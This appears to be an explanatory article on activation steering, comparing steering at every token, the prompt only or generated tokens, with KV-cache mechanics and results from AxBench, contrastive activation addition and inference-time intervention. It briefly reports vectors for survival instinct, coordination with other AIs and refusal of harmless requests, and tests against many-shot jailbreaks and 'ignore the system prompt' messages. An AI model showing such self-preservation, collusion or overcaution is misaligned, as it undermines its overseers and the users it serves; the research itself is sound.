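# Which tokens to steer: adding steering vectors to every token, the prompt only, or the generated text only

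## How a steering vector is added at chosen tokens

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it runs. A researcher picks a behaviour, such as answering in German or refusing dangerous requests, finds a direction in the activations associated with it, and adds that direction, called a steering vector, to the activations. The model's weights don't change, and the prompt need not mention the behaviour. Researchers have steered sentiment, topic, toxicity, refusal, truthfulness and styles of reasoning in this way.

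Researchers usually compute a steering vector as a difference in means. They run the model on examples that show the behaviour and on examples that do not, average the activations within each group, and subtract the second average from the first. To use the vector, they must also decide which layer to edit, how strongly, and at which tokens. They differ most visibly in their choice of tokens. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists four options from earlier research: every prompt token, only the last prompt token, every generated token, or every prompt and generated token. How these options differ depends on how a model gets from a prompt to an answer.

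### Tokens, layers and attention

A token is a unit of text, often a word or a piece of one, which the model represents as a vector of numbers. The model passes these vectors up through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each token has one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write a layer as two additions:

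$$\tilde{h}_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_{1:i}^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde{h}_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde{h}_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream of token $i$ as it enters layer $\ell$. Attention gathers information from token $i$ and the tokens before it. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network) processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each token $i$ into probabilities for token $i+1$. Steering relies on the plus signs because, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) explains, anything added to the residual stream at one layer carries forward into every later layer.

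In attention, each layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's residual stream. Attention in these models is causal, so the model compares the query of token $i$ only with the keys of tokens up to and including $i$. It turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one and takes the weighted average of those tokens' values. A token's key therefore affects how much attention the token receives, and its value determines what it contributes.

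### Prefill, decoding and the KV cache

Because attention is causal, a token's keys and values don't change once the model has processed it, however long the text grows. Hugging Face's documentation page *Caching* gives this as the reason software can store and reuse them. The store is called the KV cache, and each layer has its own.

Generation with a cache has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass and fills the cache. In decoding, it processes one generated token per pass and adds that token's key and value to the cache. *Moment-KV* (2026), a paper on compressing the cache, counts $M$ entries after the prefill of an $M$-token prompt and $M+T$ after $T$ decoding steps.

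Sebastian Raschka's *KV cache* illustrates this with the prompt "Time flies". Prefill processes both words, and the vector at "flies" yields the probabilities for the third word. If the model picks "fast", the next pass takes only that word as input, compares its query with the stored keys and its own key, and produces the probabilities for the fourth word.

Suppose the prompt has 20 tokens and the answer has 100. Prefill processes positions 1 to 20, and the model predicts the first generated token from the residual stream at position 20. Each decoding pass then processes the newest token and produces the next one, so the remaining 99 tokens take 99 passes. The model never processes the hundredth token because generation stops there. It therefore computes residual streams for 20 + 99 = 119 positions, and steering is possible only at those positions.

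### Writing each choice as a mask

Let $m_i$ be 1 at every token that should receive the steering vector and 0 at every other token. Steering at layer $\ell$ then replaces the residual stream as follows:

$$h_i^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h_i^{(\ell)} + m_i \times c \times v$$

The steering vector is $v$ and the coefficient, the number that sets its strength, is $c$. The sequence $m_1, m_2, \ldots$ is the mask. In the example, where the generated text begins at position 21, the main choices come out like this:

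| Choice | Where the mask is 1 | Positions edited |
|---|---|---|
| Full-sequence steering | 1 to 119 | 119 |
| Generated-token steering | 21 to 119 | 99 |
| Prompt-only steering, all prompt tokens | 1 to 20 | 20 |
| Short-span steering, five tokens | 20 to 24 | 5 |

Contrastive activation addition and inference-time intervention steer generated tokens, while activation addition steers prompt tokens. Zhu and Zhu study short spans that start at the last prompt token. The shortest span is that token alone, which could also be called prompt-only steering.

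A mask can also have gaps. *VERS* (2026) steers models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and it edits only paragraph boundaries inside that reasoning. In its smallest model, it edits only those from the 256th generated token onwards. On the 100-token answer above, its mask would be 0 everywhere. The Python library steering-vectors edits every token by default, but the user can supply either a minimum token index or a list of token indices.

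Beginning-of-sequence (BOS) tokens and chat template tokens need care when choosing a mask. Many models place a BOS token before the text, so a mask over the whole prompt includes it, even though it is unusual in receiving a large share of attention regardless of the text. Chat models wrap the user's words in a template of extra tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends, so the last prompt token is normally part of the template, not a word the user typed.

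Steering coefficients aren't directly comparable across papers because papers scale their vectors differently. *Steering Awareness* (2025), which studies whether models can detect that they are being steered, leaves each vector at the length that averaging produced. *VERS* rescales the vector to the length of the residual stream at the token being steered, so a coefficient of 1 adds a vector as long as the state it modifies.

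With the same vector and layer, a coefficient that has a mild effect when added to one set of tokens can make the output incoherent when added to another. Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest coefficient at which most outputs became corrupted or incoherent. On Gemma-2B-IT, a small chat model from Google, they settled on 3 for all tokens, 5 for all prompt tokens, and 50 for either the last prompt token or all generated tokens. On Meta's Llama2-7B-Chat, the figures were 3, 5, 80 and 80, in the same order. The number of steered tokens doesn't fully explain these differences, because the threshold was the same for one prompt token as for up to 31 generated tokens (answers were at most 32 tokens long). Comparing two sets of tokens at the same coefficient is therefore not very informative, since one may be close to breaking the model while the other barely affects it.

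### How an edit at one token reaches the output

Suppose the code adds the vector at token $i$ on entry to layer $\ell$. The edit can act directly, as the altered vector continues through the remaining layers and shifts the probabilities for token $i+1$. It can also act indirectly, through attention. Layer $\ell$ and every layer above it compute the key and value of token $i$ from the altered vector, and all later tokens use those keys and values when they attend to token $i$. The keys and values of token $i$ in the layers below $\ell$ are unchanged. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) call these two paths "vertical" spread through the layers and "horizontal" spread into future tokens.

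Steering most prompt tokens affects the output only indirectly, through the keys and values that later tokens use. The vector at position 7 produces a prediction for position 8, but the prompt already fixes that token, so the model discards the prediction. Of the 20 prompt tokens, only the last makes a prediction that the model uses. An edit at position 119 affects the output only directly, through the choice of the final token, because no later token uses its keys and values.

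A short calculation shows what the indirect route does in the first edited layer. It uses Zhu and Zhu's simplified formula for attention, which leaves out normalisation and positional encoding. Adding $c\,v$ to the residual stream of a token changes its key from $W_K h_i$ to $W_K h_i + c\,W_K v$, where $W_K$ is the matrix that produces keys. A later token with query $q$ gives token $i$ an unnormalised weight of $\exp(q^\top k_i / \sqrt{d_k})$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key. Steering multiplies that weight by

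$$\exp\!\left(\frac{c\; q^\top W_K v}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

This factor does not depend on the token $i$. If the mask covers every token, the factor scales all the weights equally and cancels when the model normalises them. Steering then shifts only the values and the query of the token that is attending. If the mask covers only some tokens, the factor does not cancel, and the steered tokens gain or lose attention relative to the others. Full-sequence steering does not have this effect, at least in this layer and under this simplification. In real models the cancellation is only approximate, because they normalise the residual stream and encode position in the keys.

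Zhu and Zhu point out that steering also affects later tokens through the generated text. When steering changes a generated token, that token becomes part of the context for everything after it. Steering would therefore still influence the later text even if someone restored every altered key and value.

Prompt-only steering directly affects only the first prediction, made at the last prompt token. After that, it acts through the cache and the text already generated. Generated-token steering directly affects every prediction after the first and alters the cache entries for generated tokens, but leaves the prompt's entries unchanged. Full-sequence steering directly affects every prediction and alters the cache entries for both the prompt and the generated text. Belitsky and colleagues warn that edits at many steps accumulate, because each newly steered token also draws on tokens steered earlier,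 and that small changes can compound until text quality suffers.

### The last prompt token and the first generated word

The model predicts the first generated token at the last prompt position, during prefill. A mask that starts at the first generated token cannot change which token that is, because steering begins only after the token has been selected. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, the steered and unsteered answers therefore start with the same token.

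This can matter a lot because the first word may commit the model to the rest of the answer. In one example, Zhu and Zhu steered only the last prompt token of a request for drug-synthesis instructions, and the model began its reply with "Sorry" and went on to refuse. Steering only the generated tokens could not have changed the first word of the reply, so it would have had to redirect the answer from the second token on.

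Descriptions of methods often don't make clear whether the last prompt token is steered. With a 20-token prompt and a 100-token answer, "steering during generation" could mean editing the 99 positions from 21 to 119, or editing the last position of every forward pass. The last position in prefill is position 20, so the second version edits 100 positions and also affects the first token of the answer.

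Belitsky and colleagues add steering vectors to the model's stored keys and values instead of the residual stream. After the model processes the prompt, their method edits the keys and values of a single token once, at every layer. They wanted to edit the last token of the prompt, but by the time its keys and values are in the cache, the model has already computed its prediction at that token, so the edit cannot change that prediction. They therefore append a neutral token after it, such as a newline or a space. The model then predicts the first word at the appended token, using the edited entries.

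### Whether an edit stays for the next pass

With a cache, the model keeps the keys and values it computed from the residual stream between forward passes, but not the residual stream itself. A steering vector added at a prompt token during prefill therefore keeps its indirect effect through the whole answer without being added there again.

Without a cache, the model reprocesses the whole text on every pass. Earlier edits remain only in the words they led the model to choose, so the code must reapply the mask at the same positions each time. In the running example, the model makes 100 passes over a text that grows from 20 to 119 tokens, for a total of 6,950 positions. Prompt-only steering takes 2,000 additions, compared with 20 when using a cache. The output is the same with or without a cache, apart from rounding, as long as the code applies the mask consistently.

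If the code defines the steered token relative to the current pass, the same line can perform two different interventions depending on whether caching is on, a setting many users never check. Consider a rule that adds the vector to the last token of each pass. With a cache, the altered keys and values accumulate, and by the end every position from 20 to 119 carries an edit. Without a cache, each pass recomputes all earlier tokens unsteered and edits only the newest, so the vector acts only through the direct route, not the indirect one. The difference disappears if the mask names fixed positions in the text and the code reapplies it wherever the model recomputes them.

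With caching, a layer receives only one token's vector at each decoding step, and that vector always has index 0, wherever the token is in the text. Suppose a researcher tries to steer only a 20-token prompt by adding the steering vector at indices 0 to 19 of every input to the layer. The code will steer all 20 prompt tokens during prefill and then every generated token as well, so the researcher unknowingly tests full-sequence steering instead of prompt-only steering.

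Serving systems can reuse the cached keys and values of a shared prompt only if the model, the tokens and their positions match, as Sebastian Raschka notes. Steering the prompt changes the cached entries from the edited layer upwards, so the steering must match too. Steering only the generated tokens doesn't change the prompt's entries, so steered and unsteered requests can share them.

### Where the vector comes from and where it goes

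The mask specifies the tokens at which the code adds the vector, a step called injection. The researcher separately chooses the tokens at which to read the activations used to build the vector, a step called extraction. *Implementing activation steering*, an online tutorial, recommends the last token as a simple place to read from because its representation should encode the whole text. It then treats where to add the vector as a separate question.

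The token where a vector is read can also be the token where it is added, though often the two differ. They are the same in *Steering Awareness*, which reads the activation at the last token of prompts of the form "Tell me about" some concept, subtracts the average over 152 neutral words, and adds the result at the last prompt token, about two-thirds of the way up the model. Gao and colleagues always read at the last prompt token, whichever of their four masks they then use. Akar builds a vector for answering in German from pairs of German and English texts and reads it at the second-to-last token of the response, so that it reflects German text already in progress. His refusal vector comes from instructions without answers, and he reads it near the end of the prompt.

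Belitsky and colleagues found that, for most of their datasets, cache steering worked best when they edited a token with the same role as the one they had extracted the vector from, such as the newline after "assistant" in a chat template. They suggest that such tokens gather information about the preceding text. This result may not carry over to generated-token steering, because they edited the cache at only one token, whereas generated-token steering adds a vector from one kind of token to a hundred tokens of every kind.

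## The case for steering every token

The most practical advantage of full-sequence steering is that researchers don't have to choose which tokens to steer. They don't need to know whether a behaviour depends on the user's question, the chat template or the opening of the answer, and the same rule works for prompts of any length. The rule is also hard to get wrong in code, because the software adds the vector to everything that passes through the layer, with or without a KV cache. This avoids bugs involving caching and token indices.

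A second advantage of steering every token is that the vector acts directly on every prediction, however long the answer is. If a researcher steers only a 20-token prompt and the model writes a 100-token answer, 20 of the 119 processed positions are steered, or about 17%. With a 1,000-token answer, the share falls to 2%, and each new token has more unsteered text to attend to. This share does not measure the effect of steering, since a model can attend heavily to a few tokens, but full-sequence steering does not depend on the model doing so.

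### Resistance to the user's wording

Steering also gives the user no written instruction to contradict. A user can write text that contradicts a system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer places before the conversation, but a steering vector is not in the text.

In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used steering vectors to keep concepts out of a model's answers. They trained each vector to bring a concept or rule into the model's writing, such as including a telephone number, and then added it with a negative coefficient. When the user's message told Gemma-3-12B to ignore its system prompt, the vector scored 0.870 out of 2 for suppression, against 0.427 for a system prompt placed before the user's message and 0.171 for one placed after it. On Gemma-3-27B, the scores were 0.734, 0.275 and 0.135. Prompting did better in a test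 on a different set of concepts, where the user merely asked for the unwanted concept. On the 12B model, it scored 1.297 and the vector scored 1.035.

They also filled the prompt with a long series of questions and answers that broke the rule, an attack known as many-shot jailbreaking. As the series grew, the vector resisted the attack much better than a system prompt at the start and about as well as one at the end. Because the context was so long, they steered only the last 100 prompt tokens and the generated text. They compared steering only with prompting, so their results support steering the generated tokens about as well as steering the full sequence. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared choices of tokens in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* and found full-sequence vectors the hardest to override with prompts meant to suppress the concept, but the same vectors badly damaged the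 model's arithmetic.

Steering fewer tokens saves little computation. Stanford NLP's *On representation steering* (2025) estimates that adding a vector at each generated token increases the computation of a typical 7-billion-parameter model by about 0.0002%. With a context of 4,096 tokens, the vector uses about 0.02% as much memory as the KV cache, compared with roughly 2.5% for a 100-token steering prompt. The post nonetheless recommends that people stop citing efficiency as an argument for vectors, because the overhead of a steering prompt also becomes negligible in long contexts.

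### Who steers every token

Bao and colleagues describe full-sequence steering as the traditional practice for trained vectors, and they include the vectors in AxBench, the main benchmark for comparing steering methods. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) adds the steering vector to every token's residual stream, whichever method produced the vector.

Some of those vectors come from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features out of many thousands. Each feature has a direction that researchers can use as a steering vector. AxBench adds this direction as it would any other vector, whereas researchers at Anthropic clamped the feature to a chosen value. Researchers have also added a refusal direction at all token positions to make models decline harmless requests.

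### How AxBench trains and scores a vector

AxBench measures whether a method can work a given concept into answers to unrelated instructions, for example by making a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge whatever the user asks. The concepts come from published labels for sparse-autoencoder features, with 500 each for layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B.

Each concept has 144 training examples. In half of them, GPT-4o-mini answers an instruction while working in the concept. In the other half, the model that will later be steered answers ordinary instructions normally. The methods then build vectors from these examples in different ways:

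- Difference in means averages over whole texts here, so extraction, like injection, covers every kind of token.
- The supervised steering vector starts as an arbitrary vector, which the code adds at every token with a coefficient of 1. Training adjusts it to make the concept-bearing answers more probable.
- ReFT-r1, the benchmark's own method, trains one vector both to detect the concept and to steer towards it. During training, the strength of the addition is the average of the highest detection scores in the text. At test time, the method adds the vector with a constant coefficient, like the others.

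The coefficient is the largest activation along the vector times a multiplier. The benchmark measures the largest activation on the texts used to test concept detection, except for sparse autoencoders, where it takes the figure from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features. It chooses the multiplier separately for each vector from 14 candidates. For each concept, the model answers 10 instructions at all 14 multipliers, with up to 128 tokens per answer. That makes 140 answers per vector, or 70,000 for one method on 500 concepts. The benchmark uses five of the instructions to pick the best multiplier and the other five to compute the reported score.

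A language model acting as judge gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($s_c$), relevance to the instruction ($s_i$) and fluency ($s_f$). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{overall} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{s_c}+\frac{1}{s_i}+\frac{1}{s_f}}$$

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the concept, relevance and fluency scores, so it is 0 if any of the three is 0. An answer that scores 2 for both fluency and relevance but never mentions the concept gets 0, where an ordinary average would give it 1.33. An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 1 gets 1.2. Choosing a multiplier therefore means finding a compromise among the three scores. Wu and colleagues found that relevance fell steadily as the multiplier rose, for every method. At the earlier layers, the concept score rose and then fell.

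Steering vectors added to every token did poorly in the original benchmark. Averaged over the four settings, prompting scored 0.894, ReFT-r1 0.543, difference in means 0.239, sparse autoencoders 0.165 and the supervised steering vector 0.026.

Better training has since raised these scores greatly without changing which tokens receive the vector. In their later paper, Wu and colleagues varied the coefficient at random during training instead of fixing it at 1. At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, this raised a trained vector's score to 0.663, compared with 0.072 for the fixed coefficient in AxBench. Their new training objective, RePS, trains the vector so that adding it makes the answer containing the concept more likely relative to the plain answer, and removing its direction makes it less likely. RePS raised the score to 0.756, above the 0.698 for prompting, but prompting still scored higher on larger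 models.

Choosing the right feature also helps sparse autoencoders. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoder features perform almost as well on AxBench as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, when a supervised procedure selects and labels them. The low scores of 2025 are therefore weak evidence about whether steering every token is a good idea.

Each new vector needs its own search over multipliers, which remains a drawback. Bao and colleagues avoid this search by training the multiplier together with the vector. Researchers still have to tune the training settings, but once per layer of a model instead of once per vector. With the standard objective, which makes answers containing the concept more probable, joint training raised the full-sequence score from 0.663 to 0.736 on Gemma-2-2B and from 0.798 to 0.919 on Qwen2.5-32B. With a RePS-type objective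 on Gemma-2-9B, the score barely changed (0.892 before, 0.886 after).

### The objection that prompts steer unevenly

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, object that a constant coefficient is unlike anything a prompt does. They treat prompting as a form of activation steering and measure it. They take an answer that the model wrote under a steering prompt, such as an instruction to flatter the user, and run the model over that answer twice, once after the steering prompt and once after the plain prompt. Subtracting the activations gives the contribution of the steering prompt at each token $i$ of the answer:

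$$\Delta_i = h_i^{\text{steering prompt}} - h_i^{\text{plain prompt}}$$

Constant steering could reproduce these differences if they all had the same direction and length. Heyman and Vandeputte accept a shared direction as a working assumption, but the lengths vary widely. In Llama-3.2-3B, the flattery prompt had a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others. The large differences tended to occur at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn towards or away from flattery.

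Their alternative computes a separate strength for each token from that token's own activation:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + c \, g(h_i)\, v, \qquad g(h_i) = \max(0,\; w \cdot h_i + b)$$

The learned gate $g$ replaces the mask of zeros and ones. The researcher trains its vector $w$ and number $b$ alongside the steering vector $v$. The researcher still does not pick tokens by hand, but a token gets no steering when $w \cdot h_i + b$ is negative.

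To train the gate, they collect answers written under steering prompts and, on two of their three benchmarks, discard those that lack the behaviour or are incoherent. One training objective minimises the squared difference between the steered activations and the activations under the prompt, at the steered layer and every later one. The other makes the collected answers more probable, without matching activations. They train versions that steer one layer and versions that steer all layers, as well as constant vectors with the same objectives for comparison.

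The table gives results for the first objective. In the Persona Vectors benchmark, models are pushed towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination, and the scores measure how strongly the trait appears, out of 100. Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted each method's coefficient until its answers were as coherent as those from prompting, so the comparison is not between arbitrary coefficients. The AxBench rows use concepts for layer 20 and are scored from 0 to 2.

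| Test | Layers steered | Constant | Token-specific | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona Vectors, Llama-3.2-3B | one | 57.4 | 66.8 | 91.5 |
| Persona Vectors, Llama-3.1-8B | one | 50.1 | 74.7 | 95.7 |
| Persona Vectors, Qwen2.5-7B | one | 48.8 | 60.9 | 71.6 |
| Persona Vectors, Llama-3.2-3B | all | 95.8 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
| Persona Vectors, Llama-3.1-8B | all | 91.3 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Persona Vectors, Qwen2.5-7B | all | 83.6 | 83.9 | 71.6 |
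| AxBench, Gemma-2-2B | one | 0.311 | 0.367 | 0.731 |
| AxBench, Gemma-2-9B | one | 0.903 | 0.900 | 1.075 |
| AxBench, Gemma-2-2B | all | 0.783 | 0.871 | 0.731 |
| AxBench, Gemma-2-9B | all | 1.053 | 1.120 | 1.075 |

On Persona Vectors, the gate's lead over constant steering is largest when the vector is added at one layer, which is the usual way to steer. Steering all layers shrinks the lead, and on Llama-3.2-3B constant steering wins. On AxBench, the gate instead leads by more when all layers are steered, on both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. With one layer, it leads slightly on the 2B model and ties with constant steering on the 9B model.

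The gap between constant and gated vectors was widest on IFEval, a test of formatting instructions such as writing without commas. With one steered layer and the second objective, models followed 11% to 19% of the instructions with constant vectors, depending on the model, and 55% to 66% with gated vectors. This test is less informative about full-sequence steering, because the code steered only the response. Heyman and Vandeputte also fixed the coefficient at 1 for both methods instead of searching for the best value, which may have disadvantaged the constant vectors.

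In a side result on Persona Vectors, they compared steering both the question and the response with steering the response alone, and saw no substantial difference. For constant vectors trained on the first objective and compared at a coherence of 80 out of 100, also steering the question changed the trait score from 78.1 to 79.3 on Llama-3.2-3B, from 87.9 to 89.0 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 73.5 to 71.6 on Qwen2.5-7B. If that holds more widely, steering the prompt as well as the answer barely changes the strength of the effect.

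### What defenders of constant steering can reply

Constant steering is simpler than gating. It needs one vector and one number, and difference in means supplies the vector without any training. A gate adds a second vector that someone must train and interpret. This argument is somewhat weaker because the constant vectors that come close to the gate in the table are trained ones, which needed the same collected answers as the gate. Untrained difference in means, at one layer, reached only 28.9 to 34.8 on Persona Vectors when its coherence matched that of prompting.

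Defenders can also question whether a vector needs to imitate a prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte found that, at the layer where a constant vector is added, the activations were further from those under a prompt than they were without steering. A few layers later, they were closer than without steering, and in an example from Llama-3.2-3B the changes had begun to follow the prompt's uneven pattern. The later layers seem to make some of the adjustments that a gate would make. On IFEval, training for the right answers usually worked better than training to match the prompt's activations.

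The gate may also be less secure than a constant coefficient. It computes its strength from the token's activation, which depends on everything the user has written, so a hostile prompt could in principle lower that strength, whereas no prompt can change a constant coefficient. Heyman and Vandeputte's three benchmarks do not include such attacks, so the size of the risk is unknown.

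## The case for steering only generated tokens

With generated-token steering, the model processes the prompt as it would without steering, and the vector acts only while the model writes its answer. As in full-sequence steering, the vector keeps acting however long the answer is.

Steering only generated tokens is so common that Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, define steering as adding a vector to one or more generated tokens, often all of them. Later papers usually trace the practice to two methods from 2023, contrastive activation addition and inference-time intervention, which steer slightly different tokens.

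### Contrastive activation addition

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built steering vectors for seven behaviours in Meta's Llama 2 Chat models, including refusal, sycophancy, hallucination and corrigibility (accepting changes that people want to make to the model). Panickssery has also published as Nina Rimsky, and many papers cite the method under that name.

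The method starts from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one of which shows the behaviour. In a corrigibility question, for instance, a user asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang, and the options are yes and no. The researchers make two copies of each question. They end one with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the opposite letter, so the two texts differ in a single token. They run the model on both copies, record the residual stream at the answer letter, and average the differences over all the questions:

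$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c^+,\,c^-)\in D}\Big[h^{(\ell)}(p,c^+) - h^{(\ell)}(p,c^-)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of questions, $p$ is a question, $c^+$ and $c^-$ are the two letters, and $h^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream at the letter on layer $\ell$. The subtraction removes most of what the two copies share but leaves the difference between the letters "A" and "B", which Panickssery and colleagues could always see in the activations. That difference averages out only if "A" marks the answer showing the behaviour about as often as "B" does.

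They then scale the vectors for the different behaviours to the same length, multiply them by a coefficient, and add the result at one layer to every token after the user's prompt. To choose the layer, they tested every one with coefficients of 1 and −1 on 50 held-out questions. Layer 13 worked best in the 7-billion-parameter model, and layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model.

### Why the vector has no special token

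Panickssery explained the choice of tokens by contrasting the method with activation addition, which came earlier, builds its vector from a single pair of prompts and adds it to prompt tokens. Averaging over hundreds of varied pairs reduces the noise from any one pair, so the resulting vector should encode a general tendency towards one class of answers. There is therefore little reason to expect it to work especially well at one particular token.

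This is a good argument for steering many tokens, but not for leaving out the prompt. A vector for a general tendency could just as well be added to every token of the prompt. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) follows Panickssery's recipe for the vector but adds it at every token position. Someone who reads that a paper used contrastive activation addition therefore can't be sure which tokens it steered.

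Im and Li supply a formal reason for the averaging. They look for the one vector that, added to the activation of each unwanted answer, lands closest on average to the activation of its wanted counterpart:

$$\min_v \; \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert h^+ - h^- - v \big\rVert^2$$

The gradient is zero when $v$ equals the average of $h^+ - h^-$, which is the vector that contrastive activation addition uses. Since $h^+$ and $h^-$ come from the token where the researcher reads the activations, the theorem shows that the average is the best single shift at that token, but not that it is still the best at the fortieth word of an essay.

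Panickssery and colleagues also found that behaviours appear unevenly across a text. In one answer declining to help hack a friend's Instagram account, the activations at "I cannot help" pointed towards the refusal vector, while those at the words describing the hack pointed away from it. Adding the same vector at the same strength to every generated token ignores this variation. Heyman and Vandeputte raise this objection against constant steering in general.

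### What the method achieved in 2023

The table gives the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat assigned to the answer showing the behaviour, on 50 held-out questions with no system prompt.

| Behaviour | Coefficient −1 | No steering | Coefficient +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
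| Preference for immediate reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Adding the vector raised the probability for six of the seven behaviours, and subtracting it lowered the probability for all seven. The vector also added to the effect of a system prompt. A system prompt asking for corrigibility raised the score from 0.57 to 0.79, and adding the vector as well raised it to 0.93.

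This test gives little evidence about steering over a long answer, because the model answers with a single letter. The vector can change that letter only if it reaches the token at which the model predicts it. The letters are in parentheses, so that token is presumably the opening parenthesis, and steering that one token may account for most of the effect.

Panickssery and colleagues therefore also had the models answer open questions, and GPT-4 rated the answers out of 10. On the 7B model, steering with a coefficient of 1 raised the rating for corrigibility from 2.82 to 4.70 and for preferring immediate rewards from 1.65 to 4.38. The rating for refusal stayed at 4.62. Larger coefficients made the text visibly worse.

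To check whether steering damaged other abilities, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The 13B model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it, which they call no significant effect. But they had cut each question to two options, so guessing earns 0.50. Subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the average to 0.57, which removed almost half of the model's margin over guessing.

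They also note that steering every token after the prompt limits how large the coefficient can be, because text quality degrades beyond a certain strength. They suggest that steering a smaller, better-chosen set of tokens might allow a better trade-off between strength and quality. One way to steer fewer tokens is to stop early.

### Inference-time intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) edited individual attention heads rather than the residual stream to make Meta's LLaMA-7B more truthful. Each attention layer contains several heads, which compute attention separately and add their results to the residual stream.

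Li and colleagues chose the heads using TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions written to draw out common misconceptions. From it they took 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labelled true or false. They ran the model on each pair and recorded every head's output at the last token. For each head, they then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell true answers from false ones using only that head's output. On a held-out fifth of the pairs, many probes did no better than chance, and the best was 83.3% accurate. They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes.

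For each chosen head $h$ in layer $l$, they computed a direction $\theta_l^h$ from the average output on false answers to the average output on true ones, and the standard deviation $\sigma_l^h$ of the outputs along it. The edited layer is then:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h} Q_l^h\Big(\mathrm{Att}_l^h(P_l^h x_l) + \alpha\,\sigma_l^h\,\theta_l^h\Big)$$

The matrix $P_l^h$ maps the residual stream into the head, and $Q_l^h$ maps the result back. The coefficient $\alpha$ is measured in standard deviations, and Li and colleagues settled on 15. The vector $\theta_l^h$ is zero for heads they did not choose.

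Inference-time intervention, like Panickssery's method, uses a difference in means as its direction. Im and Li report that contrastive activation addition beats inference-time intervention on all seven behaviours they tested in Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example by 87.5 to 79.2 on refusal. But their version of inference-time intervention adds the trained classifier's direction to the residual stream. Li and colleagues had already tried that direction and dropped it after finding it weaker than the difference in means. Im and Li's result therefore compares two ways of computing a vector and doesn't help decide which tokens to add it to.

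Li and colleagues scored answers by multiplying truthfulness by informativeness, so a model cannot score well by always replying "I have no comment". The method raised this score from 30.5% to 43.5% on LLaMA-7B. On two chat models built on LLaMA, it raised the score from 32.5% to 65.1% (Alpaca) and from 51.5% to 74.0% (Vicuna). Few-shot prompting, which puts example questions and answers before the real question, reached 49.5% on LLaMA-7B, and adding the intervention raised that to 51.4%. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 35.7% to 40.2%. These results come from the first generation of open models. The comparisons are with prompting, fine-tuning and the unsteered model, so, like Panickssery's scores, they show that the method worked but do not isolate the effect of which tokens were steered.

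### Where the first shift falls

In inference-time intervention, Li and colleagues repeat the shift "for each next token prediction" and illustrate it with a sketch of the computation at the last token. On this description, the first shift falls on the last prompt token, so it can change the first token of the answer. Contrastive activation addition, as Panickssery and colleagues describe it, starts one token later, so it can affect only the tokens after the first.

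A second version of the method steers far more of the prompt. Since the shift is the same at every token, Li and colleagues point out that its sum over the heads of a layer can be stored permanently in the model as a bias, a constant that the layer adds to its output:

$$\mathrm{Bias}_l = \alpha \sum_{h} Q_l^h\big(\sigma_l^h\,\theta_l^h\big)$$

The Llama 2 model published with the paper stores the steering directions as a bias in the weights, which adds almost no compute. But a bias in the weights applies to every token the layer processes, including the prompt tokens during prefill. Unless the software switches the bias on only after the prompt, the published model steers the full sequence, so testing it would not show the effect of steering only generated tokens, even though it uses the same directions as the paper's generated-token method.

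### What an unaltered prompt protects

The main argument for not steering the prompt is that the model's representation of the user's request stays accurate. Suppose a user pastes in a contract and asks for a summary, and the operator steers the model towards a cheerful tone. Steering every token would alter the cache entries for the whole contract, while steering the generated tokens would change only how the summary is written.

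Steering only generated tokens can also match where the vector is added to where it was extracted. Panickssery and colleagues read activations at the answer, after the question has ended, and steer the tokens that follow the question. A vector read there may not have the right meaning inside a user's question. Belitsky and colleagues found that steering works best at a token like the one the vector came from, which gives some support to this argument, though they edited only one token.

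Steering only the answer leaves the stored record of the question intact, but the model may still use that record differently. Because of the attention factor worked out earlier, the model can attend more to its own recent words and less to what the user wrote, and this imbalance matters more as the answer grows. The vector also changes the queries that the answer's tokens use to attend to the question.

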